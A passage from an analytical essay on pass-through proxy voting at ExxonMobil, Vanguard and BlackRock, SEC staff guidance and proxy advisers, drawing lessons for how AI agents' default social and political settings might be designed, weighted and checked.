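That figure is a better argument on routine business than on contested questions. Suppose 1,000 shareholders never vote, and one in ten would sign up for an instruction that matched their views. If 900 of them agree with the board, a two-way programme, with options on both sides, produces 90 votes for the board and 10 against, and a one-way programme omits only the 10. If they divide evenly, the two-way programme produces 50 votes on each side, and the one-way programme omits the 50 against. The distortion is largest when shareholders disagree most, which is also when the board most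 needs the votes.

As You Sow and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility asked the SEC to withdraw its approval of ExxonMobil's programme, citing a rule that normally limits a proxy to a single annual meeting (*Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote*, 2025). ExxonMobil answers that shareholders who can override the instruction at each meeting have not given up their vote. Seward & Kissel, in *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting*, doubts that this protects much, because people who have given the instruction may stop looking at the ballot. In the *City of Hollywood Complaint* (2025), a police pension fund called the programme an "unlawful entrenchment device". A federal judge in New Jersey later transferred the case to Texas because its connection to New Jersey was too weak (Law360, *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit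 To Texas*).

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, proposed on behalf of a city pension fund that the programme offer "multiple independent options". ExxonMobil replied that more options would conflict with state law and with its directors' duties. The proposal, which included an option to vote automatically against management, won 23.5 percent of the votes at the May 2026 meeting, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Exxon wins shareholder backing for legal move to Texas*. Because the board opposed the proposal, the programme voted its participants' shares against it unless they intervened. The enrolled shares were too few to change the result, but a larger programme of this kind could defeat proposals to reform it.

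SEC staff took up the question in October 2026. Mayer Brown's *New CFIs On Standing Voting Instructions In Retail Voting Programs* (2026) explains that federal rules do not require a company to offer any instruction besides support for its board. A company may add an option to follow a third party's recommendations if shareholders get them free and in time to override them. Daly set a much stronger condition for fund programmes, that investors should have a sufficient number of options.

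Staff were more cautious when they extended standing instructions to funds on 29 September 2026. Their letter to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum concerns votes that investors cast as shareholders of the fund itself, such as those on its directors, and does not affect how the fund votes at companies. Dechert's *Directed Voting No-Action Relief for Registered Funds and BDCs* (2026) lists the extra conditions. The instruction cannot cover contested director elections or changes to the contract with the fund's main manager. Investors must be able to exclude fund mergers and increases in certain marketing fees from the instruction. Every independent director must approve the programme, and the board must renew it at least every three years.

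The Forum had argued that the remaining matters carry less risk of directors or managers serving themselves. According to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Staff Clears Path For Regulated Funds To Implement Shareholder Directed Voting* (2026), there is no policy reason to exclude contested elections for funds when companies such as ExxonMobil may include them. The SEC could equally remove this inconsistency by excluding contested elections for companies. A one-way instruction is easiest to accept when the people who receive the votes have little to gain from them.

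### Defaults in electricity contracts

Experiments on household electricity give a better idea of how defaults might work for AI agents, because an electricity contract is a private purchase with public effects. Ebeling and Lotz (2015), in *Domestic Uptake of Green Energy Promoted by Opt-Out Tariffs*, ran a randomised trial with 41,952 German households on an electricity supplier's website. Customers could pay slightly more for renewable power. Some had to tick a box to get it, and others had to untick a box to avoid it. Among those who bought a contract, 7.2 percent took green power when the box was empty and 69.1 percent when it was already ticked.

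If nobody rejected the default simply because it was the default, about 7 in 100 buyers wanted green power enough to tick the box, and about 31 wanted to avoid it enough to untick the box. The other 62 took whichever product the supplier had selected. All of them had the box in front of them while buying electricity, so difficulty in reaching them explains little of their inertia.

Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021) studied a larger change over a longer period in *Large and Persistent Effects of Green Energy Defaults in the Household and Business Sectors*. Two Swiss suppliers had made a more expensive renewable tariff the default for existing customers, who could switch back. Among more than 200,000 households and several thousand businesses, around 80 percent stayed with the green tariff, and the effect lasted at least four years. Businesses behaved much as households did, although they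 might be expected to watch their costs. The suppliers did not assign customers at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the German trial, but it shows that most customers did not switch back even after they had time to notice the bill.

These results count against the hope that being personally affected will make people choose more readily with an agent than with a fund, since electricity customers were paying for the default themselves. But many people approve of renewable power in principle and may have been glad that someone had selected it for them. If half of an agent's users objected to a default and knew about it, more of them would probably opt out.

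### Defaults for an AI agent

Daly finished his speech by imagining an AI agent that reads hundreds of company ballots and assesses them against a person's "expressed values". This would remove most of the work of voting, but only for people who had expressed some values. The provider would still need a default for everyone else, as it would for any agent that lets users choose its stance on public questions.

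Neutrality is an obvious default for people who do not choose, but Fisher, Appel, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that an AI system can only approximate it. People disagree about what counts as neutral, and bias also enters through the training data, the system's design and its exchanges with users. The paper adds that complete neutrality would not always be desirable. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, it treats neutrality as a matter of degree, and it proposes eight techniques for approximating it, including refusing to answer, presenting a range of reasonable views and being open about bias.

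Their argument allows that some defaults are better than others, but a provider that wants to approximate neutrality has to decide what to measure it against. In the fund example, copying the outside shareholders is neutral when measured against their vote, but not against what the fund's own investors would have wanted. An agent is in a harder position than the fund because there is usually no vote to copy.

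Suppose a user asks an agent to order office supplies, and one seller is cheaper while another has lower emissions. The user has never said how much emissions should count. If the agent refuses to consider emissions, it buys from the cheaper seller, as it would for a user who had told it to ignore them. It could instead hand the decision back to the user, which is more honest but becomes tiresome many times a day. Declining to take a stance works better in conversation, where an agent that gives no opinion on a carbon tax leaves the user free to form one.

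Balance has a similar limit. An agent can describe both sides of an argument in one answer, but it cannot send a single order to both sellers. Over many orders, a provider could divide purchases between them as a fund divides its votes. It would have to set the proportions, perhaps from an opinion poll or from the settings of users who had made a choice. Using those settings would create the same problem as a fund copying the choices of the investors who made one. If 2.3 percent of users chose a setting, the share at Vanguard in 2026, each of them would in effect determine the behaviour of about 43 agents, including their own.

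The agent might instead act on the view it infers from the user's past conversations and purchases. For a user with clear convictions, this could come closer to what they want than any uniform default. But the inference could easily be wrong. Even investors who pick an ESG fund may not want it to vote for environmental proposals, and conversations and purchases are less clear evidence of a user's politics than the choice of a fund. Users may also resent the guess, even when it is right. An agent that showed its inference and asked for confirmation would reduce both problems, though the user would have to respond.

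A provider could avoid setting a default by making everyone choose before they first use the agent. Uptake by headcount would then be 100 percent, but that figure would be weak evidence of conviction. People setting up a new product want to start using it, and many would accept whichever option came first or looked most ordinary. They would also be choosing before they knew which questions would arise. The agent could instead ask at the first purchase where the answer would change the result, which would give users something definite to think about. The provider would still have to decide which differences were large enough to justify an interruption.

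Under conditions set by SEC staff, funds cannot use standing instructions to win approval for a new contract with their main manager. This suggests that, whichever default an AI provider uses, it should not let a default or a one-way setting commit users' agents to its own side where it has money at stake. Examples include when an agent drafts a user's comments on a proposed AI law or chooses between the provider's services and a rival's.

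## Who writes the options

Most people stay with the default, and those who do choose are limited to the policies the asset manager offers. The manager decides how many policies to include, which firms will write them and how to describe them to investors.

### Vanguard's five policies

Vanguard offers five policies. The default is its own Fund Proxy Policy. The Company Board-Aligned Policy follows the recommendations of each company's board, and the Mirror Voting Policy copies the votes of other shareholders. Proxy advisers write the other two. The Glass Lewis ESG Policy favours more disclosure on environmental, social and governance matters. The Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused Policy votes against all environmental, social and political proposals unless they contribute directly to the company's revenue.

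Vanguard, Glass Lewis and Egan-Jones all claim that their policies are good for investors' money, but they disagree about how to make it. Vanguard's own policy aims to maximise long-term returns. Glass Lewis defends its ESG policy on the ground that better disclosure can reduce a company's risks and create opportunities, while Egan-Jones (2025) states that its "wealth-focused" policy does not treat ESG factors as material risks. The name "wealth-focused" obscures this disagreement because it suggests that the other policies put something ahead of investors' wealth. It also doesn't indicate that the policy can be hard on a company's leaders. Egan-Jones recommended votes against several directors of the clothing company Under Armour because the company had underperformed for so long during their tenure.

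The table shows how investors who made an active choice divided their assets, according to Vanguard. The percentages measure money rather than people. Columns may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Policy | Who decides the votes | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | Each company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | Glass Lewis | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
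| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | Egan-Jones | Not offered | Not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Fund Proxy Policy | Vanguard's funds | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Mirror Voting | Other shareholders | Not offered | Not offered | 1% | 1% |
| Not Voting | Nobody | 2% | 2% | Removed | Removed |

Three of Vanguard's five policies usually produce the same vote on environmental and social proposals. One follows company boards, which rarely support such proposals from shareholders. The wealth-focused policy rejects most of them by rule, and Vanguard's own policy routinely opposes them. Together these three policies held 88 percent of the participating assets. Vanguard presents the spread of choices as a sign of diverse perspectives, since no single policy drew more than 38 percent in 2026. If it had instead listed three policies that usually support such proposals and one that opposes them, the supporters would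 have looked divided.

The table also shows the ESG policy's share falling and the company boards' share rising. This doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the investors, the funds and the menu all changed. Participating assets grew from $0.63 billion to $151 billion. Unless its value has changed a great deal, the money behind the 2023 choices is only about 0.4 percent of the 2026 total, so the last column would hardly differ if every one of those early investors had switched. In dollars, the ESG policy grew from about $0.28 billion to about $18 billion.

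The mix of funds probably explains part of the ESG policy's decline. According to Vanguard, four-fifths of the investors who chose a policy in its ESG fund in 2025 picked the ESG policy, compared with 11 to 16 percent in the other seven funds. The ESG fund was one of three in the programme in 2023, but the programme had 32 funds by 2026, so the ESG fund almost certainly counted for much less in the average.

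Changes to the menu had a large effect in 2025, when Vanguard removed "Not Voting" and added the wealth-focused and mirror policies. The wealth-focused policy took 23 percent in its first year. If investors had divided the other 77 percent in the same proportions as in 2024, the board-aligned policy would have had 23 percent, the ESG policy between 18 and 19, and Vanguard's own policy 33. The actual figures were 24, 18 and 35. The ESG policy's share therefore fell about as much as it would have if the new option had been added and the older ones had stayed equally popular relative to each other. Few investors who had picked the ESG policy are likely to have switched to one that rejects ESG proposals by rule, which suggests that much of the new policy's support came from newly arrived money. To show how many people switched, Vanguard would have to publish the same investors' choices from year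 to year.

### How well the policies match people's views

*How Well Do Voting Choice Policies Represent Public and Investor Preferences?* (Montagnes, Peskowitz and Sridharan, 2024) tested a longer menu, the 14 policies from ISS and Glass Lewis that BlackRock offered to institutions at the time. In December 2023 the researchers surveyed 3,485 American adults through an online survey marketplace and weighted the answers to match the adult population by gender, race, age and education. Each person gave opinions on 37 of 46 issues, such as whether a company should have an independent chair or a target of net zero carbon emissions by 2050. The researchers then read the policies, which averaged 57 pages, and worked out what vote each one called for on every issue.

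The agreement score is the percentage of issues on which a person and a policy take the same side. The researchers matched each person with whichever of the 14 policies scored highest for them. The best match scored 76.7 percent on average, and 77 percent for people who owned stocks. The Glass Lewis ESG policy was the best match for more people than any other, while the three big managers' own policies were among those with the lowest average scores.

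The researchers also constructed a policy that supports whatever most respondents support. It scored an average of 78.1 percent when applied to everyone. When they added it to the menu, or replaced the worst existing policy with it, the average best match rose to 83.7 percent.

The 78.1 percent is an awkward result for pass-through voting because a single policy, with no choice, fitted people slightly better than a perfect selection from 14 policies did. Real investors would not select perfectly, because the full menu runs to nearly 800 pages. *How Proxy Voting Policies Fail to Reflect Investor Ideologies* (Montagnes, Peskowitz and Sridharan, 2025) argues that better alignment would strengthen the legitimacy of corporate decisions. If this is right, a manager could gain some of that legitimacy by surveying its investors and improving the default, which is close to what Fisch and Schwartz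 propose.

The study probably makes the existing policies look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers assumed that a policy would vote against any issue it did not mention. This may explain much of why Glass Lewis's corporate-governance policy had the lowest average score of the 14, at 28 percent, since 33 of the 46 issues were environmental or social. The Ash Center's *How Well Do Voting Choice Policies Represent Investor Preferences?*, which reports on a talk by Montagnes, notes that the survey also asked what people would ideally want without making them consider trade-offs. Proposals to disclose information were popular, but some people might have liked them less had the questions mentioned a cost. The researchers also scored the majority policy on the same answers they used to construct it, which gave it an advantage.

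In the talk, Montagnes called investors "modestly well represented", a milder verdict than the earlier paper's. A later version of the study, *How well do voting choice policies represent investor preferences?* (2025), allows some topics to matter more than others and still finds that a majority policy can improve the match. It also finds that the existing policies cluster together on two of the dimensions along which investors differ. One runs from left to right, and the other measures support for socially conservative restrictions on what managers may do. An investor whose views are far from these clusters has no close match among the existing policies.

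Some people lack a good option because of where they invest. BlackRock's trial for individuals offered seven outside policies, listed by Lund, but not Glass Lewis's ESG policy, which institutions could choose. Ordinary savers in the trial therefore couldn't choose the policy that suited the most people in the survey. According to a response to Brav and colleagues on CorpGov.net, none of the large index managers offers a policy focused on reducing externalities, the costs that a company imposes on others.

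### The influence of proxy advisers

Lund argues that the present programmes give more power to proxy advisers than to individual investors. Few investors will check whether an adviser's votes follow its policy. The asset manager says it checks, but its voting team is already stretched.

Even a careful check may not settle what the investors wanted. Lund imagines a fund whose investors have chosen a sustainability policy from ISS. A shareholder proposes environmental disclosure, but ISS considers the proposal badly thought out. Voting against it could be a sensible application of the policy or a betrayal of the investors who chose it, and nobody asks them. Vanguard acknowledges in a footnote that votes may differ from what an investor expected, because three of its policies involve judgement. Its other two, board-aligned and mirror voting, are mechanical. Vanguard says it selected policies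 partly because past votes had been consistent with the written guidelines.

Advisers also have weaker reasons than managers to vote well. Lund notes that they owe investors no fiduciary duty, have no stake in the result and typically earn money from the companies they assess. Egan-Jones says it avoids this conflict by not selling consulting services to companies. But advisers can take positions that a large manager would avoid for political reasons. In 2022 ISS recommended support for 75 percent of environmental and social shareholder resolutions and Glass Lewis for 41 percent, while the four largest managers supported well under 30 percent. ISS and Glass Lewis differ enough that a manager influences its investors' votes by choosing which firm to hire.

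Brav and colleagues suggest paying advisers according to how many investors choose their policies, or by some other measure of quality, because the usual fixed fee gives advisers little reason to improve. Paying by the number of investors could reward an attractive name as much as a good policy. Brav and colleagues also suggest that the SEC require advisers and managers to disclose the votes cast under each policy, which would make it easier to tell a good policy from one that only has an attractive name.

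In October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that in 2027 it would stop issuing a single benchmark recommendation on each ballot item, the house view that many clients had followed. It plans to give clients several perspectives instead, including one closer to company management and one centred on sustainability. This should make it harder to accuse the firm of deciding how a large part of the market votes. But its staff will still write the options, deciding what each perspective covers and how it applies to a particular ballot.

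### Short menus and open ones

In *Open Proxy*, Griffin sees the programmes as a first step at best. At worst, he writes, they are a marketing ploy and a cynical attempt to escape regulation and blame by offering a "carefully constrained choice". He proposes letting investors delegate their votes to a proxy adviser they choose. In an earlier draft, which Lund quotes, any genuine adviser that met certain minimum requirements could offer a voting plan.

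Brav and colleagues reject an open system. They argue that few investors will spend time reading policies, so a manager can offer only a small number, even though a short menu cannot reflect everyone's preferences. At Vanguard, about 98 percent of eligible investors have not chosen from a list of five policies, which supports their argument. A longer list would do little for people unwilling to compare five. Managers also have little reason to pay for a more elaborate system, which could drive away investors who care mainly about low fees.

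This is a good argument for showing most people a short list, but a manager could do so and still accept other policies from investors who ask for them. Members of a church or campaign group could then adopt a policy their group had written, and other investors wouldn't have to read it. As You Sow already publishes voting guidelines. Checking each policy would cost the manager money, but institutions can already supply their own. The harder problem is who draws up the short list. Managers do so now, and Griffin objects that they have an interest in keeping the choice undemanding.

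Montagnes and colleagues' results offer a partial solution, because replacing one policy raised the average best match by seven points without lengthening the menu. A manager could also ask investors a dozen questions and suggest the closest policy, so they wouldn't have to read them all. Whoever wrote the questions would then have much of the influence that the menu's writer has now.

### Drafting a setting for an agent

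An AI provider that offered social settings would face the same decisions about what to include in each one and what to call it. Existing voting policies with similar names can differ in content. ISS and Glass Lewis both publish climate policies that support net-zero targets, but according to Montagnes and colleagues, only Glass Lewis's also supports disclosure of pay gaps between men and women.

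Two agent settings called "climate-conscious" could differ even on climate. Suppose a user asks for office furniture, and one seller charges $1,000 for goods that caused 500 kilograms of carbon emissions, while another charges $1,080 for goods that caused 300 kilograms. Buying from the second seller saves 0.2 tonnes for an extra $80, or $400 a tonne. An agent whose setting values a saved tonne at $100 would buy from the first seller, and one whose setting values it at $500 would buy from the second. Both settings could honestly be called "climate-conscious", and most users would not know which one they had.

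"Balanced" is harder to define. It could mean halfway between two other settings, in which case the provider could move the middle by adding a more extreme option at one end. It could also mean the average value in a survey, or the provider's default under a more attractive name. A provider could reduce the confusion by stating the rule beside the name, for example "pays up to $100 to avoid a tonne of emissions".

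The list would also leave out some issues. A provider might offer settings for climate and data privacy but none for animal welfare, union labour or buying from local firms. An open system would be easier to run for agents than for funds, because users can already write instructions in their own words, and a trade union or consumer group could publish a setting for its members to copy. The agent could also explain a long setting to the user. This would remove some of the reading that makes short menus necessary, although the user would be relying on the provider's own model for the explanation.

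### Who sets the bounds

The person who writes a setting may not have full control over what it does. BlackRock, for example, vets the voting policies that clients bring to it. It has said it might question a policy of opposing all mergers, because such a policy may not consider the facts of each case. The vetting protects other investors in the fund, but it also means that clients can customize their policies only within limits that BlackRock accepts.

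In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude AI models that describes several layers of limits. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, businesses that build products on the models can adjust their behaviour within those bounds, and users can make further adjustments that the business allows. Under the constitution, the models should give balanced information on contested political questions by default, but a business may change this.

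Some limits on users' choices are easy to defend: a provider should refuse a setting that tells an agent to reject suppliers because of their owners' religion. Other limits would mainly protect whoever imposes them. A travel company that earns commission on flights might switch off a setting that favours trains, and a customer who had chosen that setting elsewhere might not realise it no longer applied. Publishing the limits would at least let users see whether the provider or the business had ruled out a choice.

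Governments can also influence the options without regulating them directly. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance directing agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

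The order's exception for users leaves room for social settings, since a user who picks one has asked for the judgement it contains. The order therefore mainly constrains the default. It also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideological "dogma" that neutrality excludes. A later government could keep the principle and substitute a different example. If AI systems can only approximate neutrality, as Fisher, Appel, Park and colleagues argue, a purchasing official has to decide which approximation is good enough.

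The order covers only what federal agencies buy, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But a provider that wants government contracts may find it cheaper to give everyone the same default than to maintain two. Ordinary users would then receive a default partly shaped by a customer with much more buying power than they have.

### Whether the agent follows the setting

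A setting also has to change what the agent does, and research on language models gives some reason to doubt that it will. In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models using Synthetic Personas* (2025), Bernardelle, Fröhling, Civelli and colleagues told models to adopt particular identities and gave them a political questionnaire. All the models moved substantially when told to hold right-wing authoritarian views, but less when told to hold left-wing libertarian ones. They may have had less room to move that way, since most of the identities had already placed them in the left-libertarian region. Even so, two settings that look like opposites on a menu could move the agent very different distances from its default.

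Answers to a questionnaire are also weak evidence of conduct. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values models stated with the actions they selected, using about 14,800 actions across twelve cultures and eleven social topics. The two often did not match, and the size of the gap varied with the model and the situation. An agent poses a similar risk, since it might describe itself as climate-conscious when asked and then order from the cheapest seller.

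An agent may also drift from the user's chosen stance during a long task. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li et al., 2024) tested pairs of chatbots in conversation and found that they drifted significantly from their initial instructions within eight rounds. Those models are now old, and newer ones probably stick to instructions better. But an agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, with the user's setting stated only at the start.

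These studies did not test agents spending real money under a social setting, so they don't show how often one would fail. A provider could find out by running the same thousand purchases under every setting and publishing how many orders changed. If a "climate-conscious" setting changed only three of them, users would have little reason to care that it was offered. Lund cites a comparison of this kind that BlackRock published for voting policies. On environmental and social proposals at S&P 500 companies in 2023, BlackRock's standard policy went against management 4 percent of the time, ISS's standard policy 37 percent and ISS's sustainability policy 73 percent.

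## What divided choices add up to

Even if every voting policy or agent setting works as described, many people's choices can combine into a result that none of them picked. Critics of pass-through voting fear that when investors' choices split a fund's votes, the fund loses influence over the company.

### The fragmentation objection

This objection has three premises: a large block of votes influences management, divided votes partly cancel each other out, and engagement (private discussion between an investor and a company's management) becomes less effective when the asset manager no longer controls the votes.

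The claim about large blocks has fair support. One active manager, whose firm picks companies instead of tracking an index, told Gomtsian and Gosling that holding 5 or 6 percent of a company and voting consistently gave the firm "a lot of influence", even where the company disliked the pressure. They also cite research showing that votes and engagement by the three big index managers changed how companies handled climate change and diversity. Large blocks also help other shareholders. Brav and colleagues point out that an activist can lobby a handful of big holders instead of thousands of small ones.

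A fund's votes for and against a proposal cancel each other out. A fund with 10 percent of a company's votes adds 10 percentage points to one side's lead if it casts them all the same way, but only 2 points if it splits them 60 to 40. In general, a block of size *s* that casts a fraction *p* of its votes in favour and the rest against changes the lead of the side in favour by *s* × (2*p* − 1), which is zero when the block divides evenly.

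The interviewees worried most about engagement. A manager's requests carry an implied threat to vote against the board, and the threat is weaker when the manager has fewer votes. Some active managers also feared losing access to executives, whom they need to meet for investment research as well as for voting. One portfolio manager said executives "want to deal with whomever is making the decision". Split votes can also confuse the message, because a company learns little from a vote against its board unless it knows the reason, and clients do not always give their manager one. Brav and colleagues add that a manager with fewer votes gains less from engagement and also pays to run the voting programme, so it may engage less.

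Some clients reach the same conclusion about their own influence. One asset owner had such small stakes in companies that it preferred to find a like-minded manager and benefit from the influence of that manager's trillions in assets. An official at a regulator said that directing votes "sounds wonderful, but it doesn't actually do anything" for a small pension fund. Clients who take back their votes may also lose influence over the manager. Gomtsian and Gosling, drawing on a model by Andrey and Nadya Malenko, warn that the manager would then have less reason to consider the views of clients who disagree with it, and its own interests could have more influence on the votes it still casts.

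The damage so far may not be large. Companies have long received split votes from clients with separate accounts, and complicated chains of custodians already made it hard to identify who was behind a vote. Only one of the six large British companies interviewed could recall a split vote that caused a material surprise, and it could not establish whether pass-through voting was responsible.

In *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, Brav, Cain and Zytnick studied voting records from 2015 to 2017 and found that individual shareholders affected as many proposal outcomes as the three big index managers did. These shareholders owned their shares directly, so the finding does not show what fund investors would do. But it suggests that votes can affect outcomes without a single manager casting them.

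### Dispersing power on purpose

Supporters of pass-through voting can accept all three premises and reply that its purpose is to disperse the managers' power. The objection is a defense of influence that Fisch and Schwartz said managers had no standing to use on contested public questions. If a fund's investors divide 60 to 40, a lead of 2 points represents their views better than a lead of 10. One company interviewee acknowledged that it is hard to argue against asset owners who want more control, and said that companies learn of concerns from divergent votes that they might otherwise not hear.

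This reply works best when investors disagree about goals. Nearly all of them want competent directors, but two voting policies may judge competence differently and so cancel each other's votes. Dividing the block of votes then makes it harder for investors to achieve a goal they share.

The reply also depends on managers' lost power going to investors, when some of it may go to proxy advisers or company executives. Brav and colleagues therefore argue that a good programme should, at least initially, leave managers enough votes to have a reason to study companies and engage with them, and that any power managers give up should go to investors whose chosen policies closely match their own views. The researchers suggest that the programmes' small effect so far may even be desirable while design problems remain. In *The Proxy Voting Revolution*, from the Fuqua School of Business, Brav leaves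 open whether voting choice will empower investors or only appear to.

Dividing the manager's block can also let a large client combine its own votes. A pension fund may already meet companies whose shares it holds in a separate account. If it can also direct the votes on its pooled shares, it has more votes to back what it says in those meetings. This helps large institutions, but not an individual who owns one index fund and has no access to company boards.

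### When the benefits are likely to outweigh the costs

Gomtsian and Gosling examined when passing votes through is worthwhile. In the summer and autumn of 2025 they interviewed 46 executives from 33 organisations active in the British market: thirteen asset managers, seven asset owners, six companies, five firms that provide voting services and two regulatory bodies. They describe a three-way trade-off between representing investors' preferences, using information about companies, and keeping the means of influence (voting, engagement and the decision to buy or sell shares) together.

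For an active manager, these three activities support one another. Meetings with executives inform its investment decisions, its research informs its votes, and its votes give it leverage in the next meeting. An index manager cannot sell a company's shares because it dislikes the company's strategy, so separating its votes from the other activities does less harm. It also tends to have more clients with conflicting views. Several asset owners made this distinction, and were content to leave votes with their active managers while directing the votes in their index funds.

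The paper concludes that benefits are most likely under three conditions:

- the manager's clients have strongly divergent preferences;
- engagement and voting are not central to what the manager sells, so that separating them costs little;
- asset owners use pass-through voting selectively and responsibly, with appropriate oversight.

Large index funds usually meet the conditions about clients and costs. The condition about careful use is much harder for individuals to meet, because a menu doesn't let them direct votes only on the subjects they understand.

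The interviews are better evidence of how the costs arise than of how large they are. The researchers mostly spoke to specialists in voting and engagement, who may value that work more than their firms' commercial staff do. The paper also focused on institutions, so it has little direct evidence about individual savers.

### How many results would change

Brav and colleagues estimated what would happen if the menu covered all of Vanguard's funds and everyone used it. For each of the 132 shareholder votes in the 2025 season that ended with between 40 and 60 percent support, they divided Vanguard's shares among the voting policies in the proportions investors had chosen in the trial, then recalculated the result.

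Fourteen of the 132 results would have changed. Six shareholder proposals and two management proposals that failed would have passed, and six management proposals that passed would have failed. Another 84 results would have moved closer to the threshold without crossing it, and 34 would have moved further away. The table shows three of the 2025 reversals and one from a similar exercise for 2024.

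| Company and proposal | Vanguard's vote | Actual support | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay: make it easier for shareholders to call a special meeting | Against | 49.0% | 55.2% |
| Kohl's: approve executive pay | For | 55.3% | 45.3% |
| The Chefs' Warehouse: elect Richard Peretz as a director | Against | 49.2% | 54.5% |
| Tesla (2024): adopt simple majority voting | For | 53.1% | 49.6% |

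In the eBay estimate, Vanguard's funds held about 57.3 million shares and voted most of them against the proposal. The Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis ESG policies, which had attracted 23 and 18 percent of participating assets, both called for votes in favour. Switching 41 percent of Vanguard's shares to "for", plus a small number from mirror voting, adds about 23.6 million votes, or 6.2 percentage points, to the proposal's support.

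The assumption that everyone chooses matters most. If investors with only 3.8 percent of the assets had chosen, as in 2026, and had picked the same mix of policies, support at eBay would have risen by about 0.2 points and the proposal would still have failed. The mix of policies matters less in this case. If everyone had chosen in the 2026 proportions, support would have risen by about 5 points, still enough for the proposal to pass.

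The 2024 estimates are more sensitive to assumptions. Brav and colleagues found two reversals, both at Tesla, by assuming that 36 percent of Vanguard's shares would have gone to policies that did not support the proposals. In Vanguard's published figures for that year, the board-aligned and non-voting options totaled 32 percent. At 32 percent, Tesla's simple-majority proposal would have nearly tied, and the proposal to elect every director each year would still have passed with about 50.2 percent.

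Fourteen votes is about a tenth of the close votes in 2025 but a very small part of all voting. That season, just the eight funds then in Vanguard's programme voted on nearly 14,000 items. But close votes may matter more than you would expect from their number, because companies try to avoid losing them.

These results complicate the fragmentation objection. Twelve of the fourteen reversals in 2025 would have gone against management. Vanguard usually sided with management in these contests, so dividing its votes would have put more pressure on executives. At Tesla, however, it supported the shareholders' proposals, so dividing its votes would have helped the board. Dividing a fund's votes reduces support for whichever side its manager favours, and whether executives benefit depends on which side that is. The estimate covers only votes, not any loss of influence in private meetings.

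### Whose choices weigh most

Fund votes are weighted by money, and in Vanguard's data richer and poorer investors choose differently. The table covers clients who held the participating funds directly with Vanguard in 2025 and had chosen a policy. It groups them by their investable assets at Vanguard, and the percentages appear to measure the money in each group rather than the people. The table leaves out mirror voting, which drew less than 1 percent in every group.

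| Policy | Under $100,000 | $100,000 to $500,000 | $500,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $5 million | Over $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass Lewis ESG | 40% | 35% | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | 8% | 10% | 11% | 17% | 30% |
| Company Board-Aligned | 18% | 19% | 21% | 22% | 22% |
| Vanguard's own policy | 34% | 36% | 37% | 38% | 35% |

The ESG policy was the most popular in the poorest group and the least popular of these four in the richest. Overall it drew 18 percent, much closer to the richest group's figure than to the poorest's, because the largest accounts had a great deal of weight. The wealth-focused policy drew 24 percent overall but no more than 17 percent in any group below $5 million, so clients above that level probably held about half of the participating money or more.

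Choices also varied by age and sex. Among direct clients, 42 percent of those under 45 chose the ESG policy, compared with 17 percent of older ones, as did 28 percent of women and 16 percent of men. Wealth may explain part of the age gap, since older people have had longer to save, but Vanguard did not publish figures that separate the effects of age and wealth.

The pattern continued in 2026. Segal (2026), in *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate*, reports that 38.8 percent of investors under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16.2 percent of those aged 62 to 80. Among women, 25 percent chose it, compared with 15 percent of men. The shares for women and men are both higher than the 12 percent of assets that the policy drew across the programme, so they must cover a different group of investors or count people instead of money.

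A majority of investors can therefore hold a minority of the votes. Suppose 1,000 investors choose between an environmental policy and a board-aligned one. Nine hundred have $20,000 each and 100 have $1 million each. If 540 of the smaller investors and 20 of the larger ones choose the environmental policy, it has the support of 56% of the investors but about 26% of the votes.

| | Environmental policy | Board-aligned policy |
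|---|---|---|
| People | 560 (56%) | 440 (44%) |
| Assets | $30.8 million (26%) | $87.2 million (74%) |

Weighting votes by assets makes sense when the question is how to earn a return, because a person with $1 million in a badly run company loses fifty times as much as a person with $20,000. It makes less sense for a public question such as whether to close a power station, because people who live next to the station may have smaller retirement accounts than people who live nowhere near it.

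### How agents' influence would be weighted

AI agents have no register of shares, so nobody would have to decide how much each user's choice counted. In markets, influence would follow spending, because sellers would respond to the money. Suppose 990 people each spend $1,000 a year through agents and ten companies each spend $1 million. If 700 of the people and none of the companies choose a setting that favours low-emission sellers, those 700 make up 70 percent of the customers but only about 6 percent of the spending.

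When agents write to officials or post in public, influence would depend more on the number of messages. A person who runs five agents all day could produce far more than someone who opens an assistant once a week. This would also favour richer users, because access to agents costs money. However, a committed campaigner with a modest budget could have more influence than a wealthy user who took no interest.

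These inequalities exist without agents, because rich people buy more and well-funded groups write more letters. Agents could widen them by making each extra message almost free, or narrow them by helping people who lack the time or confidence to write. A social setting would not correct the weighting in either case, since it controls the direction of a user's influence, not the amount.

### Acts that offset and acts that accumulate

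Suppose 100 users let their agents write to a regulator about a proposed rule, and 60 agents argue for it and 40 against. If the regulator only counts letters, the two sides largely offset each other and the rule's supporters lead by 20. If the provider had fixed a single stance for all the agents, one side would have led by 100. In this case, letting users choose breaks up a block that nobody authorised, which is what supporters of pass-through voting want. But officials still have 100 letters to read, and one well-argued letter may outweigh many routine ones.

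If few users chose a stance, though, the block would stay mostly intact. At Vanguard's 2026 uptake rate, about 977 of every 1,000 agents would follow the provider's default, and if that default allowed lobbying, they would all argue for the same side. A default of not lobbying would avoid this.

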